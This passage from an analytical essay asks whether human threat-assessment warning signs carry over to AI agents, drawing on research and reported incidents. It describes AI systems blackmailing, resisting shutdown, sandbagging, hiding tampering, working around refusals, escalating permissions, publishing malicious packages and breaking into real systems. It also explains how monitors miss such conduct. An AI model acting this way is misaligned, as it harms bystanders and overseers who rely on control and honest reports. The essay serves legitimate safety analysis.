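Recognising a test becomes a problem if the model then behaves differently. Lynch and colleagues examined this in their blackmail scenario by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was being tested.

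This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, because the researchers didn't assign the belief at random. The model may have been more likely to suspect a test in runs where it was already inclined to behave well. But a gap of this size gives developers good reason to doubt a clean result from any test the model recognised.

A model's written reasoning can help developers decide which test results to doubt. Korbak and colleagues list this among its uses. If the reasoning shows that the model suspects a test, developers can set the result aside or build a more convincing test. Forensic assessors seldom have this advantage, because people who are trying to impress them seldom say so. Developers will lose some of it if models stop writing their suspicions down.

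### Reading a model's internal activity

Some researchers are therefore trying to find out what a model is working on without relying on what it writes. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information between its layers. Monitors that read only the model's text and actions don't have access to activations.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate activations into English. The method uses two copies of the model. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the original activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The description therefore has to carry information about the activation, but nothing in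 the training requires it to be true or even readable.

At Anthropic, the researchers used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so in its written reasoning, and they checked the findings with other methods. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the work, descriptions of this kind appeared on 26% of the problems in a widely used coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations with users who had agreed to share their data.

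This comparison is useful because it includes the harmless population that many studies of human warning signs lacked. The low rate in real conversations suggests that the method doesn't indiscriminately report that an AI system suspects a test. But we can learn little about planned harm from this comparison, since noticing a benchmark is not a sign of bad intentions.

*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that the descriptions may also contain false claims and that they vary with the layer researchers examine, so a single alarming sentence shouldn't count as a finding. An investigator would need to see the same theme repeatedly and then confirm it in some other way, as a threat assessor would with a second-hand remark.

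Lindsey, who works on these methods at Anthropic, expects companies to need them more as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Over the year to December 2026, Lindsey's team shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One of its priorities is now to catch misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words.

Investigators can also use a model's internal activity after something has gone wrong. Lindsey reports that inquiries into recent incidents, in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, often depended on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Such an inquiry starts with a known incident, so it can't show how often the same internal activity appears in harmless sessions.

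These methods could become unreliable in the same way as written reasoning. If developers rewarded a model for activations that translated into harmless-sounding descriptions, the model might learn to produce such activations without behaving any better.

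## Can observers tell harmful intent from confusion, role-play or ordinary diligence?

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to repair a script that copies the company's files to a backup server every night. During the job, the agent asks its supervisor who gets an alert when logging fails. A careful engineer might ask the same thing, because the backups could stop unnoticed if nobody gets the alert. But an agent that meant to send the files somewhere else would also want to know who would notice if logging stopped.

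The agent may be diligent and need the answer for the repair. It may be confused, perhaps because it has misread a vague instruction as a request to redesign the alerts. It may be role-playing, if something in the files resembles the start of a story about a rogue AI and the model is continuing it. Or it may be planning harm. The question would read the same in all four cases. The agent's written reasoning might help, but it can omit important reasons for the question, so an observer also needs tests that don't depend on the agent's account.

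### The comparison with ape-language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes the best-developed sceptical case. It argues that research on scheming has repeated the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s. One chimpanzee, Washoe, learned 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan she signed "water bird", which became famous as evidence that she could invent phrases.

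The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results from his own chimpanzee, Nim, but he recorded every session and counted the signs. The videos showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was sixteen signs begging for an orange in no particular order. The apes might have been signing more or less at random until they got a treat, and most earlier researchers had done nothing to rule this out.

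Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in work on scheming, some of which relies on anecdotes that people have exaggerated in retelling. In a well-known case, GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker on TaskRabbit and lied to get him to solve a test meant to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit, and had to operate the website because the model couldn't browse.

Other studies lack a suitable control condition or never state a null hypothesis, the more ordinary explanation that the data would have to rule out. In one experiment on "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did, as expected of a model that follows instructions. Perfect behaviour doesn't work as a null hypothesis either, because any system with some randomness will occasionally do something odd.

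They also think that much of the alarm comes from the cover stories. A model that wavers between finishing its maths problems and shutting down sounds frightening. Nobody would worry if conflicting instructions made it waver between recommending two desserts, though the experiment would have the same structure.

Their last complaint is about mentalistic wording, such as saying that a model "pretends" or "understands that it is scheming". They compare a model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster doesn't show what the actor wants or how the actor will behave offstage.

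An observer who read one log and reported that the backup agent "wanted to know if it was being watched" would be making most of these mistakes. The observer would be relying on one case, without comparing it with other agents, and would be assuming the agent's motive by writing "wanted".

Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models. They are right that anecdotes can't show how often a model misbehaves, but a single well-documented case can still show that safety training has failed. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post by a researcher at the same institute, argues that the blackmail in experiments by Lynch and colleagues is strong evidence of such a failure, but that it doesn't show whether the model was playing a role or reasoning that blackmail would serve its goals.

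### What later studies have answered

Other researchers at the institute, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), tried to do better in *Propensity Inference*. They published their research questions and methods in advance, then ran 23 models 628,653 times in 11 simulated settings. In one setting, an assistant chose which messages a chief executive would see and could suppress one that recommended discontinuing the assistant.

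The researchers varied twelve features of these settings independently. Six were "strategic", meaning they should matter to a system pursuing its own goals, such as a threat to replace it or a conflict between its goals and the humans'. The other six included the date and instructions about whether to consult people. The two groups explained about equal amounts of the variation in bad behaviour.

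Giving the AI a goal, or a conflict with the humans' goals, multiplied the rate of bad behaviour by roughly 1.5. When either change clearly affected a model in a given setting, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Human review of the AI's actions had large effects less often, and their direction was less predictable. Review is the feature closest to the backup agent's question, and these results suggest that the models' bad behaviour depended more on their goals than on who might notice.

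Researchers often adjust a scenario until a model misbehaves, then remove the threat to the model and see whether the misbehaviour stops. The misbehaviour will probably become rarer whatever its cause, because the researchers tuned the scenario with the threat in place. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this bias by tuning their scenarios on random combinations of features.

This answers much of the complaint about controls and statistics, but not the complaint about theory. The researchers acknowledge that they never built an explicit model of what the AI systems believed or were trying to achieve. In one setting, a user asked for an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips, and failing to send it counted as bad behaviour. When goals conflicted, recent Claude models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email. They may just have been cautious, so the researchers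 may have counted a sensible question as misconduct.

For this reason the paper calls the behaviour "unsanctioned" rather than "misaligned", which implies a cause. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary for general readers, goes further, saying the results support the view that earlier examples partly reflected "genuine misalignment". The paper's caution seems better justified, especially since the researchers designed the settings to bring out bad behaviour and some models recognised they were being tested.

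### Dispositions instead of beliefs

The company that owns the backup script needs to know what its agent would do if nobody were watching the logs, not whether the agent has beliefs or desires. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) argues that researchers can measure such tendencies without making claims about inner experience. For example, a model can be suggestible without believing anything.

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, work this out in more detail. They treat an AI system's tendencies as dispositions, like the fragility of a wine glass. A glass on a shelf is fragile because it would probably break if something hit it hard enough, even if nothing ever does. They write the probability of a behaviour as

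p(v | π, θ)

where v is the behaviour, π stands for features of the context, and θ stands for hidden properties of the system. To measure a disposition, researchers keep the system the same, vary one feature of the context that they think matters, and record how often the behaviour occurs. They don't need to know how the system works inside, just as someone can find the force that breaks a glass without studying its chemistry.

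On this account, a capability depends on how hard the task is, while a propensity depends on the incentives. A blackmail rate from one scenario therefore measures propensity under only one set of incentives. For the backup agent, v might be switching off the logs, and π would include whether anyone gets the alert. If the agent were much more likely to switch off the logs when nobody would get the alert, the company would have reason to worry, however it described the agent's state of mind.

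The researchers have to decide whether they are measuring the model alone or the whole backup agent, which also includes the model's instructions and tools. Voudouris and colleagues point out that a fragile glass in a padded box is still fragile, although the glass and the box together may survive a fall. Similarly, the same model might behave differently in another job.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) raises an objection to inferring a disposition from behaviour. Two systems could behave identically in every condition researchers test and still have different dispositions, which would show only in other conditions. Voudouris and colleagues accept that nobody yet has a good theory of which features of the context matter for AI systems. Without one, the company can't be sure that a result from a test server will hold when the agent has access to customer records.

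The dispositional view weakens the comparison with actors, because a company loses its backups even if the agent that deleted them was playing a villain. The cause matters mainly for deciding what to do next, because removing a few melodramatic files might be enough to stop role-play but wouldn't stop an agent that meant harm.

### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations of the backup agent's question predict different behaviour when the company changes something. The predictions in the table follow from what each explanation means and don't come from an experiment.

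| Explanation | New task that doesn't involve logging | No permission to change the logs | Clear instructions that say who gets the alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diligence | The question stops. | The question continues, because the repair still depends on the answer. | The question stops, and the agent uses the answer in the repair. |
| Confusion | The question stops, unless the misunderstanding carries over. | Little changes. | The question stops, along with any odd behaviour that the misunderstanding caused. |
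| Role-play | The question continues while the story-like material is still there. | Little changes, unless the new limit becomes part of the story. | Story-like behaviour continues until someone removes the material. |
| Hostile planning | The question continues if the agent could still do harm. | The question becomes rarer, or the agent looks for another way in. | The question stops, but the agent may still tamper when nobody would notice. |

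Clear instructions would stop the agent from asking in three of the four cases, including the hostile one, because it would have its answer. Observers therefore shouldn't rule out harmful intent just because the agent stopped asking.

Observers can learn more by varying the answer to the agent's question. The company could tell some copies of the agent that an engineer gets the alert immediately, and tell others that nobody gets it. If told that nobody gets it, a diligent copy would probably suggest alerting someone, while a hostile copy would probably take more risks.

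### Running the same agent again

A threat assessor can't do anything like this with a person. The Finnish police let Matti Saari keep his gun, and nobody can find out what he would have done if they had taken it.

A developer that has saved an agent's session can restore it to the moment before the question, change one fact and run it again hundreds of times. The developer can also block the original agent immediately and let a copy continue on a simulated server, so it can prevent harm and still find out whether the warning was correct.

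Suppose the company runs 500 copies with each answer. Of the copies told that nobody gets the alert, 20 switch off the logs, compared with 2 of those told that an engineer gets it. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 5,000 tries. A single pair of runs would probably have shown no difference, because both copies would have behaved the same way about 96% of the time.

Even this result wouldn't prove harmful intent, because a copy told that nobody gets the alert may conclude that the logs are obsolete and switch them off as part of the cleanup. To test this, the company could add a sentence saying that auditors need the logs every month. If the gap disappeared, the agent had probably misjudged what the logs were for. If it remained, hostile planning would be more plausible.

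The copies also need a convincing environment to act in. The real backup server will have changed since the session, and nobody would want 1,000 agents experimenting on it. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of tests that varies the possible causes of scheming separately, uses another model to make up the output of every tool the agent calls. This keeps the conditions comparable, but a capable agent might notice that the server's replies look made up.

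### Apparent resistance to shutdown

The best-known use of this method concerns models that seemed to resist being turned off. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism partway through a series of maths problems. Some readers took this as a sign of a drive to survive.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda re-examined the behaviour in 2025, in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* In their version, the model runs a command to fetch each problem. After the third problem it learns that running the command again will shut down its machine, before it has submitted any answers. They counted a run as compliant only if the model ran the command immediately. They tested several versions of the instructions 1,000 times each on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

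| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| It might get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |

The 7% looks worse than it is, because the other runs included harmless steps such as submitting the answers early. But even after the advance warning, some noncompliant runs included attempts to disable or rename the shutdown file.

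In those runs, the model's reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of them, it also included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. When the researchers moved the shutdown to after the maths problems, so that it no longer interfered with the task, the model always complied. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also each complied in all 500 runs with the clearest instructions.

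A strong drive to survive should have been clearest when the model was about to be wiped, but it wasn't. Confusion about priorities explains the results better, perhaps along with some puzzle-solving. Google DeepMind doesn't rule out a weak preference for survival, but thinks this setting is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

Palisade's own clearer instructions reduced the resistance but did not end it. When the Google DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording in their setting, it worked less well than theirs. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Resistance in these trials also depended on how clear and strong the instruction was, and the models were less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.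 As the title suggests, Palisade too connects the resistance with unfinished tasks.

One reader of the Google DeepMind post objected that this is exactly what people should worry about, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody turns the system off, and a capable AI system will keep noticing this. Developers won't think of every case where they need to add an instruction. A reply argued that the experiment is evidence only that a model may avoid shutdown to finish the job in hand, not that it tries to preserve itself whatever the job.

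The reply seems right about what the experiment shows, but the objection matters for the backup agent, which might silence an alert simply so that nobody interrupts its repair. It would have no hostile aim and might not be confused, but the company would still want to stop it.

### Newer investigations

In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues applied the same approach to several other kinds of suspicious behaviour. In one test, a model took an easy arithmetic exam after reading that if it scored above 50%, the developers would remove its abilities instead of deploying it. DeepSeek's R1 failed deliberately in 60.5% of runs, which looked like self-protection, but its reasoning suggested that it thought the user might want it to fail. When the researchers edited the documents the model read to make clear that the user didn't, the rate fell to 4.2%. The rate for OpenAI's o3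 fell from 31.6% to zero, but the researchers are less sure why because they couldn't read its full reasoning.

Another test revealed a motive that an investigator could miss by considering only diligence, confusion, role-play and hostility. R1 found a note from an earlier copy of itself, which had secretly made an exam easier so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 hid the tampering in 46.9% of runs, compared with only 7.4% when the note came from a whistleblowing developer instead. The researchers concluded that R1 was mostly trying to be consistent with its earlier self.

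An AI can also have several motives at once, and these can hide each other's effects. Researchers asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors for a company whose product helped a government track an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model warned the investors in 65% of runs. Changing the client's location to Sweden made almost no difference at first, but after the researchers had removed several other reasons to speak up, the same change reduced the rate from 19% to 3%. If the backup company changed one fact and saw no effect, that fact might still matter in combination with others.

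Asking the model to explain itself was less useful. When Kimi K2.5 had to justify its edits, it mentioned protecting investors in every run where it had warned them, and ethical concerns in 84% of those runs. Yet removing the ethical problem reduced the warnings about three times as much as any other single change. The backup agent's supervisor should still ask why it asked about the alerts, but a reasonable answer wouldn't show that the stated reason prompted the question.

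The point from which investigators restart a session also affects the results. In a guessing game that models could win by reading a secret file, Kimi K2 Thinking cheated in 65% of runs that continued from one opening paragraph and 38% of runs that continued from another. If the company restarted the backup agent just before its question, the copies would inherit whatever the agent had already written, but many copies restarted from the beginning might never reach the question. The company would need both kinds of run to find out whether the agent started with a bad tendency or acquired one during the job.

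Singh and colleagues warn that even a small edit can change more than the researcher intended, and that they rarely got an edit right on the first attempt. They recommend reading many transcripts before running experiments and checking each conclusion by several methods. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes an automatic detector whose false alarm was discovered only when people read the transcripts.

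### Testing for role-play

Role-play is harder to test than confusion because no single sentence reliably removes it. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) varied how much story surrounded the same decision. They gave one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a choice between doing something harmful and losing a goal. Some versions were a bare question with two possible answers, and others were a simulated mailbox in which the model had to find the facts itself.

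Adding a fictional setting made the model more inclined to refuse, but the conflicts in which it was more willing to do harm when asked directly tended to be the ones in which it was more willing within the story. This suggests that fiction doesn't simply replace a model's tendencies, since an actor's lines shouldn't follow the actor's own preferences. However, the result comes from only one model, and a fairly old one.

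In the blackmail experiment described earlier, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive much more often when it wrote that the situation was real, which is hard to explain if it was just playing along with an obviously fictional story.

Jaipersaud and Creager found another reason to be careful with reassuring results. In the simulated mailbox, the model did little harm mainly because many runs ended before it had made either choice, not because it refused. If most copies of the backup agent never learned how the alerts worked, their good behaviour would be weak evidence of what they would do once they knew.

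### Pooling evidence from many copies

Two people who ask the same odd question may have nothing else in common, so an assessor can't use one to learn about the other. But copies of an AI agent share the same model, and if they also have the same instructions and tools, each run is evidence about the same disposition. If an agent tampers with logs in 1 run out of 1,000, an assessor would almost certainly miss it in a single run, but about ten cases should appear in 10,000 runs.

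Pooling works less well across different jobs. Järviniemi and colleagues combined results from different models and settings. They gave each model-setting pair its own baseline rate of bad behaviour but assumed that a given change, such as adding a threat, had the same effect in every pair. They warn that the resulting comparisons between models are hard to interpret because the models differ so much in ability and in how often they recognise a test.

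Copies also differ in what they have read. If hostile behaviour occurs in 10 of 10 million sessions, as in the invented company described earlier, a random sample of 10,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of including any of those 10. The cause might be a malicious instruction that somebody hid in a single file. Other copies of the backup agent would never have opened that file and would look harmless, so the company would have to rerun the session in which the agent asked its question.

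## Which human warning signs carry over to AI systems?

A company can rerun only the sessions it notices, so it needs to know which signs to watch for. A human warning sign carries over if observers can find it in an agent's logs and agents heading for harm show it more often than agents doing ordinary work. The first condition is often easy to meet, but hardly anyone has collected the data to test the second.

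Evidence from 2026 mostly supports the expectation that warning signs consisting of actions carry over best to AI systems. Pathway behaviour, probing and persistence after a refusal all leave entries in a log. Grievance, identification, energy bursts and last resort seem to depend on a life story or a state of mind that an agent may not have. However, probing is harder to interpret than expected, and last resort may be more useful than expected.

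The table imagines each sign in the agent that is repairing a backup script.

| Sign | What it might look like in the agent | Harmless conduct that looks the same | Evidence from AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway behaviour | It looks up an outside server and collects the passwords it would need to send files there. | Planning any job that requires access | Real incidents |
| Probing | It tries a forbidden command to see what happens. | Checking what it may do | Real incidents, with mixed meaning |
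| Persistence after a refusal | The system denies it a file, and it looks for another way in. | Retrying after a technical fault | Real incidents, the best support |
| Concealment of purpose | It gives another system a false reason for a request. | Rewording an unclear request | Transcripts that users posted, and simulations |
| Leakage | It writes that its next step would harm someone. | Considering a risk in order to avoid it | Real incidents and simulations |
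| Last resort | It has no permitted way to finish and no way to stop. | Reporting that the job is impossible | Simulations and one real incident |
| Grievance | It complains that a reviewer treated it unfairly. | Disputing a decision politely | One real incident |
| Identification | It describes itself as a rogue AI. | Writing fiction | Indirect, from research on training |
| Fixation | It keeps returning to one server. | Concentrating on the job | Nothing that separates the two |
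| Energy burst | It suddenly makes thousands of requests. | Doing a large job quickly | Nothing that separates the two |
| Novel aggression | It breaks a small rule before a larger one. | Making a mistake | Nothing direct |
| Direct threat | It threatens to expose its supervisor. | Writing a villain's speech | Simulations |

### Incidents that users posted online

The largest collection of real cases comes from people who posted evidence of AI systems misbehaving. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) gathered about 3.4 million posts from X between October 2025 and March 2026. They searched for posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting deceit or alarm, and contained an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model removed clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each one from 0 to 9 for how convincingly it showed scheming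 or something related to it.

A post counted if it scored at least 5, which required clear evidence of an AI system going against its user's intentions or hiding something. An ordinary mistake also had to be the less plausible explanation. After the researchers merged duplicates, 698 incidents remained. Nearly three quarters of them scored exactly 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9. Because either disobedience or concealment was enough, the total probably includes many cases that were not scheming in the full sense, which requires both.

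On a test set of 52 posts, Claude's scores matched the human consensus slightly better (a kappa of 0.77) than the two human reviewers matched each other (0.70). Observers can therefore identify this kind of behaviour in a transcript fairly consistently, but its cause is harder to identify. In one of the most harmful cases, a user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on the user's drive. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that poor understanding of instructions may explain such cases better than a hidden goal does.

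The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole rise. But several companies released new agent models during those months, and OpenClaw, a free framework for building agents, came out. People may have been running many more agents, or posting better evidence.

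How the posts were selected matters more for judging warning signs, because people rarely post screenshots of an agent that met a restriction and stopped. The collection can show that at least one agent has done a certain thing outside a laboratory, but it can't show how often agents do it, or how often the same sign appears without any harm following.

Only AI companies have the ordinary sessions that researchers would need for comparison. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a few figures from such sessions. Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting around a restriction in fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 1 in 500,000. These rates include only the cases that the monitoring caught.

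### Persistence after a refusal

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of unwanted action on real websites. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around the limits of a web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact.

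Most of these cases began with an obstacle. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's term "persistence" for the pattern in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a tool on a university's server it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the server that would return any file and used it to copy the script's own code. It then found a flaw in that code and used the flaw to run commands.

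A monitor would have had several chances to notice this before the last step. Failing to reach a tool is routine and means nothing by itself, but copying the source code of someone else's server is much harder to explain as part of a scientific analysis.

Other cases gave less warning. Claude Mythos 5 read the settings file of a local government's property map, found access tokens in it, and used them to query the server behind the map. Programmers routinely read settings files, and the model's next step, using the tokens, was already the unwanted act.

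The false police tip involved no obstacle. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, it wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description. Anthropic thinks it was only producing sample content. The Philadelphia police said such cases involve "real victims, grieving families", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Nothing in the published account resembles a warning sign, and Anthropic didn't discover the tip for more than two months.

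Persistence is also common in the incidents that users posted. OpenAI's coding agent Codex noted in its reasoning that it was in read-only mode, then raised its own permissions and wrote a file. Another agent lost access to the chat service Discord and took over a different agent's account to keep posting.

Persistence has the best support of any warning sign, but it means something different in an AI system. A person who keeps asking about a building's guards after a refusal shows how much he wants to know. An AI agent may persist because its training rewarded finishing any task it was given. Its persistence is therefore poor evidence of malice, though it can still warn of harm, since a break-in does the same damage to a server's owner whatever the agent's motive.

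Monitors would also have to distinguish a refusal from a fault, because users want an agent to try again when a connection drops but usually want it to stop when a system denies permission. The agent and the monitor can't always tell which has happened. For example, a limit on a web-fetching tool might be a safety rule or just a result of how somebody wrote the tool.

### Pathway behaviour and probing

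In September 2026, Anthropic analysed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice machine. The model was told there was no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and the model could get online.

Mythos 5 prepared in a way that a threat assessor would recognise. It tried to get an email address, which required a phone number. To buy a number, it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service, registered with PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software, and published three versions of a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security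 company's database. The runs in these incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and the logs recorded every step.

The agent in this run had been assigned to break into a computer. Every harmless run of such an exercise also contains research, planning and preparation, so the likelihood ratio of pathway behaviour among these runs would be close to 1. This run differed because its preparation reached people who had no part in the exercise. Pathway behaviour carries over well as something to observe, but an assessor has to compare it with the agent's task, much as they would for an authorised insider.

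Probing is harder to interpret. An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It wrongly decided that it was on a replica, attacked, and stopped as soon as it realised its mistake. The model kept attacking in most of Anthropic's reruns of the session, so the stop may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but almost never questioned whether it was allowed to attack, and it went on to download user data in bulk and delete records.

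The model that asked fewer questions was no safer. A guard has slightly less reason to worry about a person who asks nothing about a building's security, but when an AI agent is about to do something drastic and hasn't asked whether it may, the missing question is a bad sign. These were only a few runs at one company, but they show that a monitor shouldn't treat every question about limits as hostile.

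Such incidents also rarely turn up in a broad search. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone, so the low rate doesn't show how a model behaves when it has one.

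### Leakage and concealment

Leakage should be easy to find in an agent that writes out its reasoning. According to Virtualization Review (2026), Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that everything was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the security certificates and thought the 2026 system date looked staged.

In July, Anthropic took this reasoning largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it later changed its mind. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the rest of the session were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Editing the session to make it more obvious that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did until the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic now calls this "biased reasoning" and says it should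 not have relied on Claude's statements about its beliefs to make such strong claims about what it believed.

Anthropic tested new monitors that look for sabotage and extreme recklessness in a model's reasoning. They caught the other incidents but missed the Mythos 5 one because the reasoning made it appear that nobody was at risk. Matti Saari's half-sister supplied her own innocent explanation when she decided he was joking, but Mythos 5 wrote the alarming statement and the excuse together, so a monitor would need to check the excuse against something outside the text.

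Concealment of purpose appears in the posted transcripts. When Gemini refused to transcribe a video, Claude Code rewrote the request as a way to help people with hearing impairments, and Gemini agreed. Similarly, the man in the shopping centre switched from asking about guards to asking about a wheelchair. A monitor needs the history of the exchange because the second request looks reasonable on its own.

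In simulations, Anthropic has also seen agents alter records and hide a change to a program. But it found no attempt to conceal evidence in the four break-ins, which did far more harm than the video transcript. An agent that hides nothing may still be dangerous, especially if it has convinced itself that its actions are allowed.

### Last resort, grievance and identification

An assessor has to infer whether a person sees violence as a last resort, but a company can often observe an AI agent's circumstances directly. It can check whether the task has any permitted solution and whether the agent has a way to stop.

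One of the four break-ins fits this description closely. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic later built an exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Without results from an otherwise identical exercise that had a permitted solution, it isn't clear how much of this behaviour the lack of one caused.

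Being under threat seems to be a less consistent warning sign. The Jerusalem Post reports that in Anthropic's 2025 simulations, blackmail and similar conduct were most likely when a model faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. But in Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment, models that had clear instructions complied even when they were about to be wiped.

AI systems may also have an internal counterpart to desperation. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* describes research on an unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers found a pattern of activity they labelled "desperation", which rose under pressure and made blackmail and cheating more likely. The pattern is equally useful as a warning whether or not the model felt anything. But outsiders can't observe this pattern, and the finding comes from controlled tests. For most companies,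 looking at an agent's remaining options is more practical than looking at its apparent mood.

The one striking example of grievance is the highest-scoring incident that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found. An agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. After the volunteer who maintains the library rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which had not explicitly called for such a post.

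The document reads like the work of someone with a grudge, but no period of brooding came before it. It was both the complaint and the attack, and the only earlier event was a rejected contribution, which is common. An assessor watching for grievances would have had almost no time to act.

Identification, in which a person models himself on earlier attackers, has a loose parallel in AI training. Anthropic believes its models learned to blackmail partly from internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on survival, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Anthropic also found that training on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably improved a model's conduct. This influence operates before any session begins, so knowing about it helps a developer choosing training texts more than a monitor reading queries.

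### Fixation, energy bursts, novel aggression and threats

Fixation is a poor warning sign in AI agents because an agent with one task is supposed to focus only on that task. An energy burst is hard to identify in a newly started copy, which has no usual level of activity to compare against. One of the models in the July incidents scanned roughly 9,000 targets, but agents also make thousands of requests in legitimate jobs. A company could compare a copy with others doing the same task, and the sign would then measure how unusual a session is.

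Novel aggression probably has no close counterpart in AI systems, because an agent has no obvious need to test its nerve. A small breach might still come before a bigger one, and companies could check their logs for this pattern. In simulations, the blackmail was both the direct threat and the harm, so the only useful warning came from what the model wrote or did beforehand.

### Lists written for AI systems

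Some researchers have started from AI instead of from human attackers. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of major threats. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, they propose seven indicators:

- scheming
- manipulation, which includes exploiting vulnerable users and coordinating with other AI systems to get around human control
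- deception
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- goal misgeneralisation, which means competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation
- gradual drift in a model's behaviour

They call a behaviour an "indicator" while it is only theoretically possible and an "indication" once somebody has documented it. The indications determine a warning level.

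| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody has observed any of the indicators. |
| 1 | Indications appear only in research or controlled evaluations. |
| 2 | Isolated incidents occur in real use, or several research findings point to the same indicator. |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use follow a consistent pattern. |
| 4 | Incidents are widespread, with three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. |
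| 5 | Control has broken down, corrections don't work, and there is harm on a large scale. |

The levels describe the state of the world for policymakers, so a supervisor can't use them to judge whether one agent is dangerous. They also mix where an incident happens with how bad it is. The malicious PyPI package came from a controlled evaluation, which suggests level 1, but it also compromised outside companies, which is closer to level 4.

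Some of the indicators presuppose what an assessor is trying to find out. For example, an assessor can mark "scheming" as present only if they already know that the agent has a hidden goal. Unauthorised acquisition of resources is a more practical indicator because it leaves traces. Mythos 5's search for cryptocurrency and a phone number would have counted as an attempt to acquire resources, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

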